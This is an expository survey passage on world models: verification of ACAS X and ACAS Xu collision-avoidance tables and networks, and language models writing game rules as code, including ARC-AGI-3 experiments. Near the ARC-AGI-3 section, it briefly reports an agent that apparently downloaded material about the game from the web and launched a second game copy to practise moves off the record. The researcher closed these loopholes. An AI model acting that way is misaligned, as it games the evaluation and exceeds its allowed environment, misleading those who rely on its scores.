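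People can audit a physics-based code one component at a time. A cloud specialist can read the cloud formula, ask where it should fail and compare its output with measurements. A reader can also find the simplifications in the equations and judge whether they suit the question. Working out from the code how hundreds of tuned parts behave together is much harder. For example, ECMWF's ensemble tends to leave record heat outside its range, a tendency that is not written in any single line of code but shows up when forecasts are scored against observations.

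An auditor has less to inspect in a learned forecaster than in an equation-based one, but some of it is informative. The training years show which extremes were absent from the network's training data. The training objective shows that a network like GraphCast produces averages, so a reader could have predicted, before running any forecasts, that it would miss record-breaking weather. Tests of known physical relationships, such as the wind balance or the link between wind and pressure in a cyclone, can expose faults that an average score hides.

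A few properties can be guaranteed without understanding the weights. For example, the updated AIFS produces no negative values for quantities such as rainfall. If a network's final layer enforces such a limit, the limit holds in any weather because it concerns only the system's output, as at Level 5 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues. Neither the equations nor the networks come with a proof of claims about the atmosphere itself, such as that tomorrow's temperature will stay below 40°C.

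## Aircraft collision avoidance: an explicit model, its proof and its neural replacement

A pilot can change the outcome of an encounter with another aircraft by climbing or turning, so a model of the encounter, unlike a weather model, takes the pilot's actions as inputs. Engineers have used such a model to compute advice for pilots, and other researchers have proved what happens when pilots follow some of that advice.

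Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS relies on a deterministic model in which the pilot responds after five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity. Real pilots don't always respond this way. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed TCAS and the other descended on an air traffic controller's instructions, although TCAS had told it to climb. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the intended successor, ACAS X, whose model treats the future movements of the aircraft as uncertain. The family includes ACAS Xa for commercial airliners and ACAS Xu for large unmanned aircraft, according to *ACAS X* by MGHPCC, a research computing centre in Massachusetts.

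### From a Markov decision process to a table of advice

The designers of ACAS X modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, a world model that gives a probability for each possible next state. They call the aircraft carrying the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) lists the state variables of run 13, a development version: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the horizontal distance between them, their relative horizontal speed and its direction, and the previous advisory. The actions are "clear of conflict", which gives the pilot no instruction, and 16 vertical advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

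The model's probabilities cover where the aircraft will go and how quickly the pilot will respond. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that advice optimised for a pilot who always responds in the same way can become less safe when real pilots respond differently. In a simplified version of ACAS X that assumes every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, the best action in the last five seconds before a collision is to issue no alert, because no response could come in time. The full model therefore allows for a wide range of delays.

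A near mid-air collision has a very large cost in the model, and an advisory has a small one. Reversing or strengthening an earlier advisory costs extra. The cost of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of each next state s′, and V(s′) is the cost of the best action available there. Dynamic programming solves this equation backwards from the moment of closest approach, when the outcome is known. Suppose a near-collision costs 10,000 and any advisory costs 10. With invented probabilities, the calculation goes as follows.

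| Ownship's situation | Cost of no advisory | Cost of "climb" | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step before, level with the intruder | 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 | 10 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,010 | Climb |
| One step before, well above the intruder | 0.0005 × 10,000 = 5 | 10 + 0 = 10 | No advisory |
| Two steps before; without a climb, a 10% chance of ending up level | 0.1 × 1,010 + 0.9 × 5 = 105.5 | 10 + 5 = 15 | Climb |

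The last row uses the results of the first two, so the computer doesn't have to list every possible flight path. In 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, had kept the problem small enough to compute this way by splitting it into two problems with fewer variables each. In flight, the system estimates the state from its sensors once a second and looks up the best advisory in the table.

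In simulations, ACAS X reduced the risk of collision by 47% compared with TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. When aircraft approached parallel runways, however, it issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of more than a third. Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute the increase to the model, which did not explicitly include such approaches.

### A second model of the same encounter

The table gives the best possible advice only if the Markov model is right. To check the table independently of that model, Jeannin and colleagues, funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, built a separate model with continuous motion and no probabilities. Seen from above, both aircraft fly in straight lines. The intruder's vertical speed stays constant, and the ownship's pilot obeys each advisory within a set delay, with at least a set acceleration. A near mid-air collision occurs when the aircraft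 come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Suppose the advisory is to climb at a rate of at least c, and the ownship is now climbing more slowly, at v. The weakest permitted response is to accelerate upwards at a until the climb rate reaches c and then hold it. If the pilot responds at once, the height gained after t seconds is

vt + at²/2 during the acceleration, and ct − (c − v)²/2a afterwards.

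Every permitted response keeps the ownship on or above this path. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder always stays more than 500 feet to the side of the path or more than 100 feet below it. The argument is the same as the one for the stopping cart, with height in place of distance. Jeannin and colleagues extended it to delayed responses and other advisories, and checked the proofs in KeYmaera X. Because the proofs use symbols instead of particular speeds and accelerations, the same conditions can be used to test later versions of the table.

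They then compared run 13 with these conditions at all 648 billion points on its grid, which took ten powerful computers about eight days. In one case, the ownship is climbing at 33 feet per second. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, descending at 25 feet per second. The horizontal gap is closing at 200 feet per second, so it reaches zero after 20 seconds. If both aircraft keep their vertical speeds, the ownship will have climbed 660 feet by then and will pass 560 feet above the intruder. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at a quarter of gravity gains only another 68 feet, while the intruder descends to 100 feet above the ownship's starting height, so they pass 32 feet apart. The advice creates a near-collision unless the system corrects it in time.

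The same advice can be right if the intruder levels off. If it does so after descending 100 feet, an unchanged climb takes the ownship through the near-collision zone, about 80 feet above the intruder, while levelling off the ownship keeps the two aircraft more than 400 feet apart. Jeannin and colleagues note that real aircraft at high vertical speeds may be more likely to level off than to continue. A table optimised for that likelihood can be unsafe in a model where the intruder never levels off.

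Even if both models allowed exactly the same movements, they could give different results, because dynamic programming minimises average cost while the proof must cover every permitted movement. In the second row of the invented example, giving no advisory is optimal but would not count as safe under the proof, because it leaves a 1 in 2,000 chance of a near-collision that a climb would remove. The designers accepted such risks deliberately, since pilots may stop trusting a system that alerts them too often.

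ACAS X also often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later, and many of the first violations were of this kind. Among the roughly 196 billion states with no earlier advisory, Jeannin and colleagues found about 15 billion in which the table's advice failed their condition and another advisory would have passed. When they also accepted advice that a later advisory could still correct in time to keep the aircraft safe, the number fell to between 32 million and 899 million of the full 648 billion states (at most 0.14%), depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. In another 11 to 14 billion states, no available advisory met this looser condition.

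In one of the remaining cases, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet above and falling faster. The table advises the ownship to keep descending. With a five-second delay before the first response and a seven-second delay before the second, even the strongest later advisory comes too late. An immediate instruction to climb would have worked.

These counts don't directly measure risk. Some grid points are more common in real flight than others, and the conditions are stricter than necessary, so some of the rejected advice is harmless. The comparison also assumed perfect sensors and covered only the grid points, not the states between them, where ACAS X interpolates. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call it a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The ACAS X team had independently found the "do not climb" fault in simulation and was already correcting it. In *Formally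 Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) objected that earlier analyses had severely restricted the intruder's manoeuvres, which limits what those analyses guarantee about real encounters.

### Replacing the table with neural networks

ACAS Xu gives unmanned aircraft advisories to turn as well as to climb or descend, and its table for turns is much larger. The state consists of the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table scores five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. Dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Even after engineers thinned out the grid, the table had 120 million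 points with five scores each and took up over 2 GB, too much for the certified computers on existing aircraft.

In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. The network replaces the table of scores, which engineers computed with an explicit world model. It does not replace the model itself, because it does not predict where the aircraft will go.

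Ordinary training worked poorly because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly the same score, so a small error can swap them. A network trained to minimise the mean squared error matched the table's turning advice in only 72 to 74% of cases. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90 to 94% by penalising errors more heavily when they pushed the scores towards a different advisory. The network needed only 2.4 MB and disagreed with the table in about 2% of all grid states, but took 50 times as long to compute an advisory. So they divided the task among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Each had six hidden layers of 45 units and about 11,000 adjustable numbers. Only one runs at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

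In simulation, the first set of small networks was less safe than the table, with 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.47. Part of the problem was a sharp jump in the table's scores that a network could not represent well. After the researchers removed the jump from the training data and made other changes, the rate fell to 1.45. The revised networks had about 21 fewer near-collisions than the table per 10 million encounters, too small a difference to establish that they are safer. They reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

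### Proofs about what the networks output

Simulations can test only a finite number of encounters, but a network's inputs can take any value within a continuous range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for proving claims about every input in such a range. The paper applied it to an early set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu. Each network had 300 units in six hidden layers, and the whole set took up less than 3 MB.

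Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A unit is therefore either on or off, and once every unit's setting is known, the network reduces to a linear formula that standard methods can solve. For example, a two-unit network might compute y = max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1). To prove that y never exceeds 3 when x lies between 0 and 2, only two of the four combinations of settings need checking, because the first unit is never off in that range. If the second unit is off, y = x and is at most 1. If it is on, y = 2x − 1 and is at most 3.

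Each additional unit can double the number of combinations, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Reluplex reduces the work by delaying the choice of each unit's setting. It starts with values that may break some of the network's rules, repairs them one at a time, and tries both settings of a unit only after repeated repairs fail. Fixing the settings of about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the rest.

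Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including these:

| Claim about the networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks; no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, under stated conditions, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 and 3.5 hours |
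| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested | Timed out |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested | 11 hours |

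They proved six of the ten properties for every network they tested. For the false claim in the last row, the proof tool found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring advice for a distant, slow intruder, failed on 35 of 36 networks. The tool could find these violations, but people had to judge whether the specification was right. The developers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

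These proofs also depend on rounded computer arithmetic. Katz and colleagues monitored and corrected the rounding errors, but say that their method does not strictly guarantee correct results. They could prove the broader claim that small changes to any input never change the outputs much, but only for small networks. That proof needs two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units.

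### Proofs about what happens to the aircraft

A claim such as "never clear of conflict when the intruder is directly ahead" concerns a single output. It has the form

for every input x in a given region, N(x) is an allowed output,

where N is the network. No world model is needed to prove it, so it belongs at Level 5 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues. But a network can satisfy this claim by turning the wrong way, turning too late, or reversing the turn a few seconds afterwards. A claim about collisions has a different form:

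for every starting state s₀ and every later step k, s_k is not a near-collision, where s_{k+1} = f(s_k, N(s_k)).

Here f is a model of how the aircraft move. Engineers call such a proof closed-loop because the network's advice changes the aircraft's position, and the new position becomes the network's next input.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a closed-loop proof for the benchmark networks that Katz and colleagues had examined. They favoured the system by assuming that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and at once. Any unsafe behaviour under these assumptions therefore can't be the result of sensor noise or slow pilots.

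Their method rounds the state to the nearest point on a grid before passing it to the network. Every state in a grid cell therefore gets the same advice, which a computer can find by running the network once. The method starts from every possible near-collision and works backwards in one-second steps. At each step it keeps only the earlier states in which the network would have given the advice that leads to the collision. If no chain of states reaches back to a normal start, with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, the rounded system is safe. If one does, the researchers replay it with the original network, without rounding, to check whether the collision still occurs.

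Bak and Tran divided the near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups and usually found a real one in less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship. The network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship can't get clear in time. In another, the intruder comes from behind and the ownship is already moving out of its path when the network turns it back. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of success, the number of near-collisions with and without the system, can hide such cases, because a system that prevents many collisions overall may still cause some.

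Random testing found far fewer kinds of failure than working backwards did. In batches of 1.5 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, an average of 17 per batch ended in a near-collision, nearly all with a slow ownship and a fast intruder. Across 100 batches, the ownship never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a failed run, but the researchers found a failure at 882 feet per second by working backwards.

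Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe for a narrower range of speeds, with the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at any speed up to 1,200. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. But the ownship speeds are close to the speed of sound, which few unmanned aircraft reach. At 964 feet per second, the original networks failed again. The model also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to cover the time between checks.

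Bak and Tran report that earlier work had obtained closed-loop guarantees for Horizontal CAS, a similar but simpler system whose networks had half as many units per layer. That proof fixed the aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second and took 227 processor hours. Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe at the same speeds in about a minute, but it left out sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay, all of which the earlier method can allow for. Two other groups verified the full set of ACAS Xu networks, but only for specific scenarios with small ranges of starting positions. Because these earlier methods use a sound overapproximation of the possible flight paths, a collision they find may not be possible in the original system.

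### From prototypes to certification

All of these failures occurred in development or research versions (run 13 of the airliner table and an early prototype of the networks), so they don't show that a system now in service is unsafe. The proofs don't certify a later version either. Julian and colleagues wrote in 2018 that using neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics would be unprecedented. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, often used for images, and still cites the ACAS Xu proofs as a sign that the approach could work for real-world networks.

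Bak and Tran suggest that rounding might make certification easier. If an aircraft used the rounding step with the networks, the proof would apply to the system that flies, though the advice would usually be slightly less precise. The system would again behave like a large lookup table, without having to store one. The network's size and design would hardly matter, because the proof only requires running it.

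The amount of computation then depends on the number of inputs. Bak and Tran's grid has two dimensions for relative position, one for heading and two for speed, so halving the spacing in all five multiplies the number of cells by 32. This is manageable for a few measurements of two aircraft, but a network that takes a camera image with thousands of pixels has too many possible rounded inputs to list.

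## Game rules written as code by language models

Engineers wrote the models of aircraft encounters by hand, but a language model can now write an explicit world model, as a short program, from a description of how something works. Researchers have mostly tried this on games. A game's true rules also exist as a program, so researchers can directly measure how much the model differs from them, which nobody can do for the weather or a car brake.

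### From a rulebook to a program that plans

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google DeepMind, uses the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the rules of a game as code. The model receives the rules in English and the records of five games between players who moved at random, and it must return a fixed set of Python functions. For tic-tac-toe, one function lists the empty squares as the legal moves, another takes a position and a move and returns the next position, and a third reports whether the game is over. Games with dice or cards also need a function that gives the probability of each roll or deal.

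The first version often contains mistakes, so the researchers turn the recorded games into tests. If X took the centre square in a recorded game, a test gives the program the earlier position and that move, and compares the program's answer with the position that followed. Other tests check the legal moves, the score and whether the program crashes. When a test fails, the language model receives the faulty code with the error message and writes a corrected version. The researchers keep several versions and usually continue with one that passes most tests, but sometimes return to one that has been revised only a few times, in case the leading version can't be fixed. They stop when every test passes or after 500 attempts. Connect Four took two calls to the language model on average, and a new chess variant took about five.

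A standard planning algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search uses the finished program to choose moves. It plays out many imaginary games from the current position, tries the more promising moves more often, and then makes the move it has explored most. Here it ran 1,000 simulations before each move. For two of the games, the language model also wrote a function that estimates how good a position is, so the search doesn't have to play every imaginary game to the end.

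Earlier systems combined generated code with planning. WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) wrote a Python model from an agent's experience, revised it whenever it conflicted with an observation, and used it to plan. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Dainese, Merler and colleagues, 2024) used tree search to guide a language model in writing and repairing the code. Lehrach and colleagues added opponents, chance and hidden information. Other researchers have had language models write models of social situations, which the next section covers.

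Games with hidden information require another function. Suppose a deck contains only a jack, a queen and a king, and the player holds the king. The opponent must have the jack or the queen, and the planner has to consider both. Lehrach and colleagues therefore ask the language model for code that takes everything a player has seen and proposes a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. A test replays this history in the program and checks that it produces the same observations the player had. A history that passes is possible under the program's rules, but not necessarily likely.

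In the easier version of this task, the training records reveal everyone's cards after the game. Lehrach and colleagues also tried a "closed deck" version, in which the records contain only what one player saw. The tests then can't compare the program's hidden states with the real ones, and can only check that the program runs and that its proposed histories reproduce that player's observations.

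### Ten games and three opponents

Lehrach and colleagues tested ten games, four of which they created so that the language model could not have learned them in training. Their agent, which combines the generated program with the planner, played against random moves, Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, and a planner that used the game's true rules. The table combines 100 matches in which the agent played first and 100 in which it played second. For the games with hidden information, it shows results for the programs trained with all cards revealed.

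| Game | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Against the planner with the true rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 wins, 195 draws | 200 draws |
| Connect Four | 200 wins | 97 wins, 103 losses |
| Backgammon | 200 wins | 15 wins, 185 losses |
| Larger tic-tac-toe (new) | 182 wins, 1 draw, 17 losses | 125 wins, 75 losses |
| Chess variant (new) | 200 wins | 67 wins, 73 draws, 60 losses |
| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 166 wins, 8 draws, 26 losses | 17 wins, 173 draws, 10 losses |
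| Hand of War (new, hidden information) | 68 wins, 14 draws, 118 losses | 51 wins, 16 draws, 133 losses |
| Bargaining (hidden information) | 8.9 points to 4.0 | 7.8 points to 5.4 |
| Leduc poker (hidden information) | Average gain of 0.8 | Average loss of 0.2 |
| Gin rummy (hidden information) | Average gain of 122 | Average loss of 116 |

The agent matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games, but many of these wins are weak evidence of better strategy. Gemini forfeited all 200 backgammon matches, 189 of the 200 in the chess variant and nearly all of those in gin rummy, because it failed to produce a legal move. Players had to work out which moves were legal, and the generated program has a function that does this. Connect Four is better evidence of strength, since Gemini forfeited only three of those matches.

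Gin rummy, which is scored in several stages, was too complicated for the method. After 500 attempts, the code reproduced only about three quarters of the test transitions, and the planner using it forfeited 94% of its matches against the planner with the true rules. With a closed deck, the average result in bargaining fell to 7.1 points, compared with Gemini's 6.5.

Two results suggest that an agent can plan poorly even with an accurate program. The backgammon programs predicted 99.93% of test transitions correctly, yet the agent lost 185 of 200 matches to a planner that ran the same number of simulations on the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues nevertheless describe the agent and this planner as similarly good in all five games without hidden information. In Hand of War, the programs predicted about 98% of transitions correctly and the proposed histories were correct about 94% of the time,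 but the agent lost 119 of 200 matches against an opponent that moved at random and won 66. With a closed deck, it won 123. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that the language model may have written a simpler description of the game when it didn't have to match the recorded hidden states.

### A program that passes its test and loses

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) isolates one way this can happen. "Verified" in the title means only that a program reproduced every transition in a sample of random games, not that it was proved correct.

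He first looked for the problem in ordinary games and did not find it. Programs written by small versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 either failed the sample test or agreed with the true game almost everywhere he checked, including in the positions a planner visited. For tic-tac-toe, he compared one program with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect a planner.

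He then looked for a rule that random players almost never trigger but good players often do. Connect Four had no such rule. For example, if a two-by-two square wins the game, planners have to change how they play, but random players also make such squares, and the rule decides 38% of their games. When random play never triggered a variant rule, the rule made no difference to planners either.

The chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues' study was more suitable. Players on a five-by-five board try to capture each other's general, and a game stops after 100 moves. Random players usually blunder before then, so only 3% of their games reached the limit in one count, compared with 43% of games between planners. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the side with more pieces if both generals are still on the board at the limit. Previously, these games were draws. The tiebreak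 decided 76 of 3,000 games between random players, or 2.5%. His estimate that it decides about half of the games between planners looks too high, because only 28 to 43% of those games reached the limit in his own counts.

A language model given the rules without the tiebreak could write a program that scored 100% on the test. Such a program also agreed with the true game in more than 98% of the positions that its own planner visited. Its errors were confined to positions at the move limit with unequal pieces, which made up less than 1% of the total but decided close games. A planner using the program scores the move limit as a draw, so it assigns no value to being a piece ahead when the game stops.

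To measure how much the missing rule lowers a planner's score, Aguilar Martín hand-wrote a version of the game that was correct except for the tiebreak. A planner using this version played 2,400 games against a planner with the true rules. As a baseline, two planners with the true rules played another 2,400. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| World model used by the planner | Average score | Baseline | Play cost |
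|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, without the tiebreak | 0.404 | 0.495 | 0.091 |
| Written by a language model from rules without the tiebreak (the 9 of 20 programs that passed the test) | 0.345 | 0.499 | 0.154 |
| Written by a language model from the complete rules (all 20 programs passed) | 0.471 | 0.495 | 0.024 |

The hand-written version gives the cleaner estimate because it differs from the true game in only one rule. The 95% confidence interval for its drop in average score is 0.065 to 0.117. The generated programs did worse, probably because they also contained other small faults. Even those written from the complete rules scored slightly below the baseline.

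Whether a faulty program passed the test depended almost entirely on whether the randomly sampled games included the tiebreak. In ten of the 20 attempts, at least one sampled game was won at the limit by the side with more pieces, and none of those ten programs reached 100%. In the other ten attempts, no sampled game ended this way; nine of the programs passed, and the tenth failed because of unrelated mistakes.

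### How likely a sample is to miss a rule

If a rule comes up in a random game with probability r, the chance that one game misses it is 1 − r, and the chance that N independent games all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. Aguilar Martín multiplies this by the play cost:

expected harm = play cost × (1 − rarity)ᴺ.

Here "rarity" means r, so a smaller value means a rarer rule. With a play cost of 0.091, the formula gives these values.

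| Share of random games in which the rule comes up | N = 20 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.011 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| 2.5% | 0.055 | 0.007 | Below 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.033 |

These are averages over many samples. A sample of 20 games has a 60% chance of missing a rule that comes up in 2.5% of games. If a program passes because the sample missed the rule, its planner loses the full 0.091, not the average of 0.055. A hundred games are usually enough to catch this rule, but they will usually miss one that comes up in one game in a thousand. Reducing the chance of missing that rarer rule to 5% takes about 3,000 games.

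The second factor is exact if the sampled games are independent. The play cost has to be measured by experiment, and the formula assumes it is the same for common and rare rules. Aguilar Martín checked this assumption indirectly by changing the move limit. When he raised it from 30 to 100 moves, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of planners' games stayed between 18% and 28%. A rule that applies at the limit therefore became much rarer in the random games but not in the planners' games. These shares come from only 120 games per setting, so the play cost could still vary somewhat.

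He also proves an upper limit on how much a faulty program can worsen a planner's play. If one planner has the true rules and another has the faulty program, and both use the same random numbers against the same opponent, their games are identical until a search first consults the part of the program that is wrong. The drop in performance therefore can't exceed the probability that a search ever consults that part, even for a position that never arises on the board. The actual drop can be far smaller than this limit, since a planner may consult a wrong rule and still choose the right move.

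The formula covers only rules missing from the sample. It assumes that the language model correctly encodes every rule that appears in the sample, so it underestimates the harm if the model fails to do so.

### Why more examples did not repair the omission

A learner cannot recover a rule from a sample in which the rule never applies. If no sampled game reaches a tiebreak, a program with the tiebreak rule and one without it give the same answers on every sampled transition, so the sample cannot show which is correct. Only the written rules or prior knowledge could decide between them.

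The language models also left out the tiebreak when the sample contained it. Aguilar Martín added games between planners to the data. He also repeatedly let the faulty program play and added the correct outcomes of its games, and he supplied 54 real transitions that involved the tiebreak. None of the resulting programs contained the rule. After he added 120 transitions from artificial positions, the larger of two GPT-5.4 models wrote a worse program, which got almost everything wrong and scored 0.05. He tried each repair only once and tested it over 30 or 40 games, so the individual scores are uncertain. When the model received the tiebreak in words, it wrote the rule correctly at the first attempt, and its program scored 0.53.

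In a larger experiment, Aguilar Martín gave the language models 40, 120 or 200 games and drew new ones for each round of corrections. All 120 programs they wrote again lacked the tiebreak. He then found a flaw in his set-up that left the models with hardly any readable evidence of the tiebreak. The error messages did not show the correct outcome, and the prompt included only the first 30 transitions, while the tiebreak can't apply before the 100th move.

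He corrected the messages so that they gave the program's answer next to the right one. All 12 new programs still lacked the rule, and nine matched everything except the transitions that depended on it. Five attempts with models from two other families also failed. In one, Claude Sonnet noticed the mismatch but concluded that a draw at the limit "already matched the specification".

Aguilar Martín thinks the language models translate the rules they receive into code and do not infer missing ones from examples. His results fit this interpretation, but when a language model is told to implement a rulebook, following the text over a few contradictory examples may also be reasonable. When the model received only example games and no written rules, all five of its programs for the chess variant failed the sample test, which gives his interpretation some further support. Five attempts with a small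 model can't settle the matter, and he says that stronger models or agents might succeed.

### Checks that found the errors

The most direct check is to test the program on positions from games played by planners. When Aguilar Martín added such games to the sample, the accuracy of the program without the tiebreak fell from 100% to 99.96%. With that score, the program fails a test that requires perfect accuracy but passes one that accepts 99.9%. Having a planner that uses the program play against one that uses the true rules also reveals the problem, but it takes many more games.

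He built a game called Beacon to show how badly a random sample can mislead. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1, which determines the only safe move on each turn. Any other move loses at once. Every safe move reveals the player's type, so an attentive opponent knows it after one turn. If both players survive eight turns each, they guess each other's type, and a player wins by guessing right when the other guesses wrong. Players who move at random have a one in two chance of surviving each turn, so both reach the final guess in only one game in 65,536.

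Aguilar Martín then wrote a program that was correct except that it reversed the opponent's type in the final round. It passed all 8,156 checks on 2,000 random games but lost all 1,200 of its matches, whereas two correct programs always draw. If a fixed program passes N fresh random games, standard statistics give 95% confidence that its errors occur in at most about 3/N of random games, or 0.15% for N = 2,000. The faulty program met this bound because its error occurs in only 0.0015% of random games, but the error occurs in every game between competent players.

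Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a planner that had the correct rules revealed the error. A search that always continued from the deepest position it had reached also found it, after 17 positions. Similarly, Bak and Tran worked backwards from near-collisions in the collision-avoidance networks and found kinds of failure that millions of random simulations had missed. Beacon was unusually easy to search because every unsafe move ends the game. In most games the number of positions grows exponentially with depth, and a search that stops early without finding an error doesn't rule out errors in the positions it didn't reach.

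When a game has hidden information, a program can have a fault that no test of transitions can detect, however large the sample. Aguilar Martín changed tic-tac-toe so that neither player can see the centre square. When he left this rule out of the description, the language model wrote a program with perfect transitions that correctly reported what the players could see in only 2% of cases. The transition test compares complete positions, so it never uses that part of the program. A separate test of the observations found the fault immediately.

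These experiments show that a program can pass a sample test and still lose, but not how often this happens in practice. Aguilar Martín chose the tiebreak because it was rare and important, and designed Beacon to be as misleading as possible. He found no comparable rule in Connect Four. His best checks also rely on a correct copy of the game to supply the right answers and a competent planner to generate the positions, and someone modelling a factory or a market would have neither.

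### Games without a rulebook

In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, an agent plays games without being told the rules. Each game is a series of levels on a coloured grid. The agent sees the grid and a list of possible actions, and has to work out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Its score depends on the levels it completes and on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means matching this human baseline on every level. Experiments in the real game use up actions and can lower the score, so it should help to try actions in a world model first.

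*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes a Python model of the game, checks the model against everything it has observed, simplifies the code and plans with it. On the 25 public games, the agent scored 41% with GPT-5.4 and 58% with GPT-5.5.

In some earlier runs, the agent had found better sources of information than a world model. In one, it appears to have discovered the game's real name and downloaded material about it from the web. In another, it appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without affecting its score. Rodionov closed these loopholes and discarded the affected results.

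His first agent combined several methods, so its scores could not show which of them helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, therefore compared four versions, each adding something to the one before:

- Text notes: the agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
- Code: it must also maintain a program that simulates the game, and a planner that uses it.
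- Simplified code: between stretches of play, it receives instructions to replace special cases with general rules.
- Checked code: it also receives templates for the program and tools that replay every recorded attempt. The program must reproduce each settled 64-by-64 grid exactly.

All four versions could write and run code at any time, so the comparison tests whether an agent that can already program also benefits from having to maintain a complete simulator. The table gives average scores in per cent. "High", "xhigh" and "max" are settings for how much the model reasons, in increasing order.

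| Model and reasoning effort | Text notes | Code | Simplified code | Checked code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 92.3 | Not tested | Not tested | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 96.0 | Not tested | Not tested | 98.8 |

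A better language model or more reasoning often mattered more than the form of the world model. Requiring code without checking it clearly helped in only one of four settings. With GPT-5.5, text notes scored 7.7 points higher than unchecked code at high effort and 2.8 points higher at xhigh. Rodionov suggests that maintaining the simulator took effort away from solving the game. Simplification improved the score in three settings but lowered it in the weakest setting, where the agent may have been reorganising a world model that was still wrong.

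Checked code came first in all four main settings, beating the runner-up by 0.6 to 6.8 points. If the four versions were equally good, one chosen in advance would have a 1 in 256 chance of doing this, so the advantage is probably real. Checked code also used the most computing, 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as text notes by a weighted count of the text that the model read and wrote. The advantage can't be attributed to replay checking alone, because this version also received templates and other tools, and Rodionov did not test checking without simplification.

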